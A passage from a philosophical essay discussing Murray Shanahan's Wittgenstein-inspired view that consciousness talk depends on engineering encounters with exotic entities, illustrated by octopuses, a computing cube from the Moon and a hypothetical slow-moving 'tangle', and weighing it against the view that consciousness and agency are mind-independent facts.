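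Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, restates his answer, which draws on Wittgenstein. People learn to use words like "conscious" by living alongside others, and the words have meaning only because of what is public, such as behaviour and the workings of brains. To ask whether an unfamiliar thing is conscious, people must first "engineer an encounter" with it, that is, get into a position to interact with it in light of purposes they can discern. With an octopus, this requires only diving gear. People have changed their minds about octopuses on public evidence of this kind. A report for the British government concluded with high confidence that octopuses show seven of its eight signs of sentience, and Parliament legally recognised them as sentient in 2022.

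Shanahan's harder case is a featureless white cube from the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation. They then find that one part of the computation simulates a world and another part controls an object in that world. Engineers add an object to the simulated world that humans can control, so people can meet whatever lives in the cube. The encounter doesn't prove that the cube's inhabitant is conscious, but it puts people in the same position as a diver with an octopus. Researchers could try something similar with the tangle by adding artificial threads they control and watching how the others respond. Shanahan acknowledges that his story assumes both sides live at roughly the same speed, which may not be true of something that takes two years to build a ridge.

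If even the cleverest people, trying their best, cannot make sense of a thing's behaviour, Shanahan thinks that talk of its consciousness serves no purpose and that there is no hidden fact about its experience. He says such things would occupy the void of inscrutability. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he explains that this void is empty because "the language of consciousness has no purchase there". He also cites a 1964 paper by Putnam, whose account of gold Scylla later used in her best argument. Putnam held in the paper that whether robots are conscious calls for a decision, and that the statement that robots are conscious has no truth value until people make that decision.

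*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* rejects this approach and holds that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, independent of social or linguistic agreement. This is easy to believe about pain, because if the tangle were in pain, that would seem to matter to it even if nobody ever found out. Agency seems less private, because acting usually changes things that other people can observe. Somebody who rejects Shanahan's view of consciousness could therefore accept a similar view of agency, and hold that the tangle is not an agent if its changes never amount to doing anything under any description.

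Even then, it matters who fails to understand the tangle. Shanahan describes the void in terms of what humans fail to understand, but for him a thing is a candidate for consciousness if an encounter with it is possible even in principle. Something humans never understand could therefore still be a candidate. If humans studied the tangle for a thousand years and gave up, visitors with longer lives and better instruments might then see at once that it had been steering the current all along. In that case, humans would have been wrong about the tangle, even though their failure gave them a good reason to stop calling it an agent.
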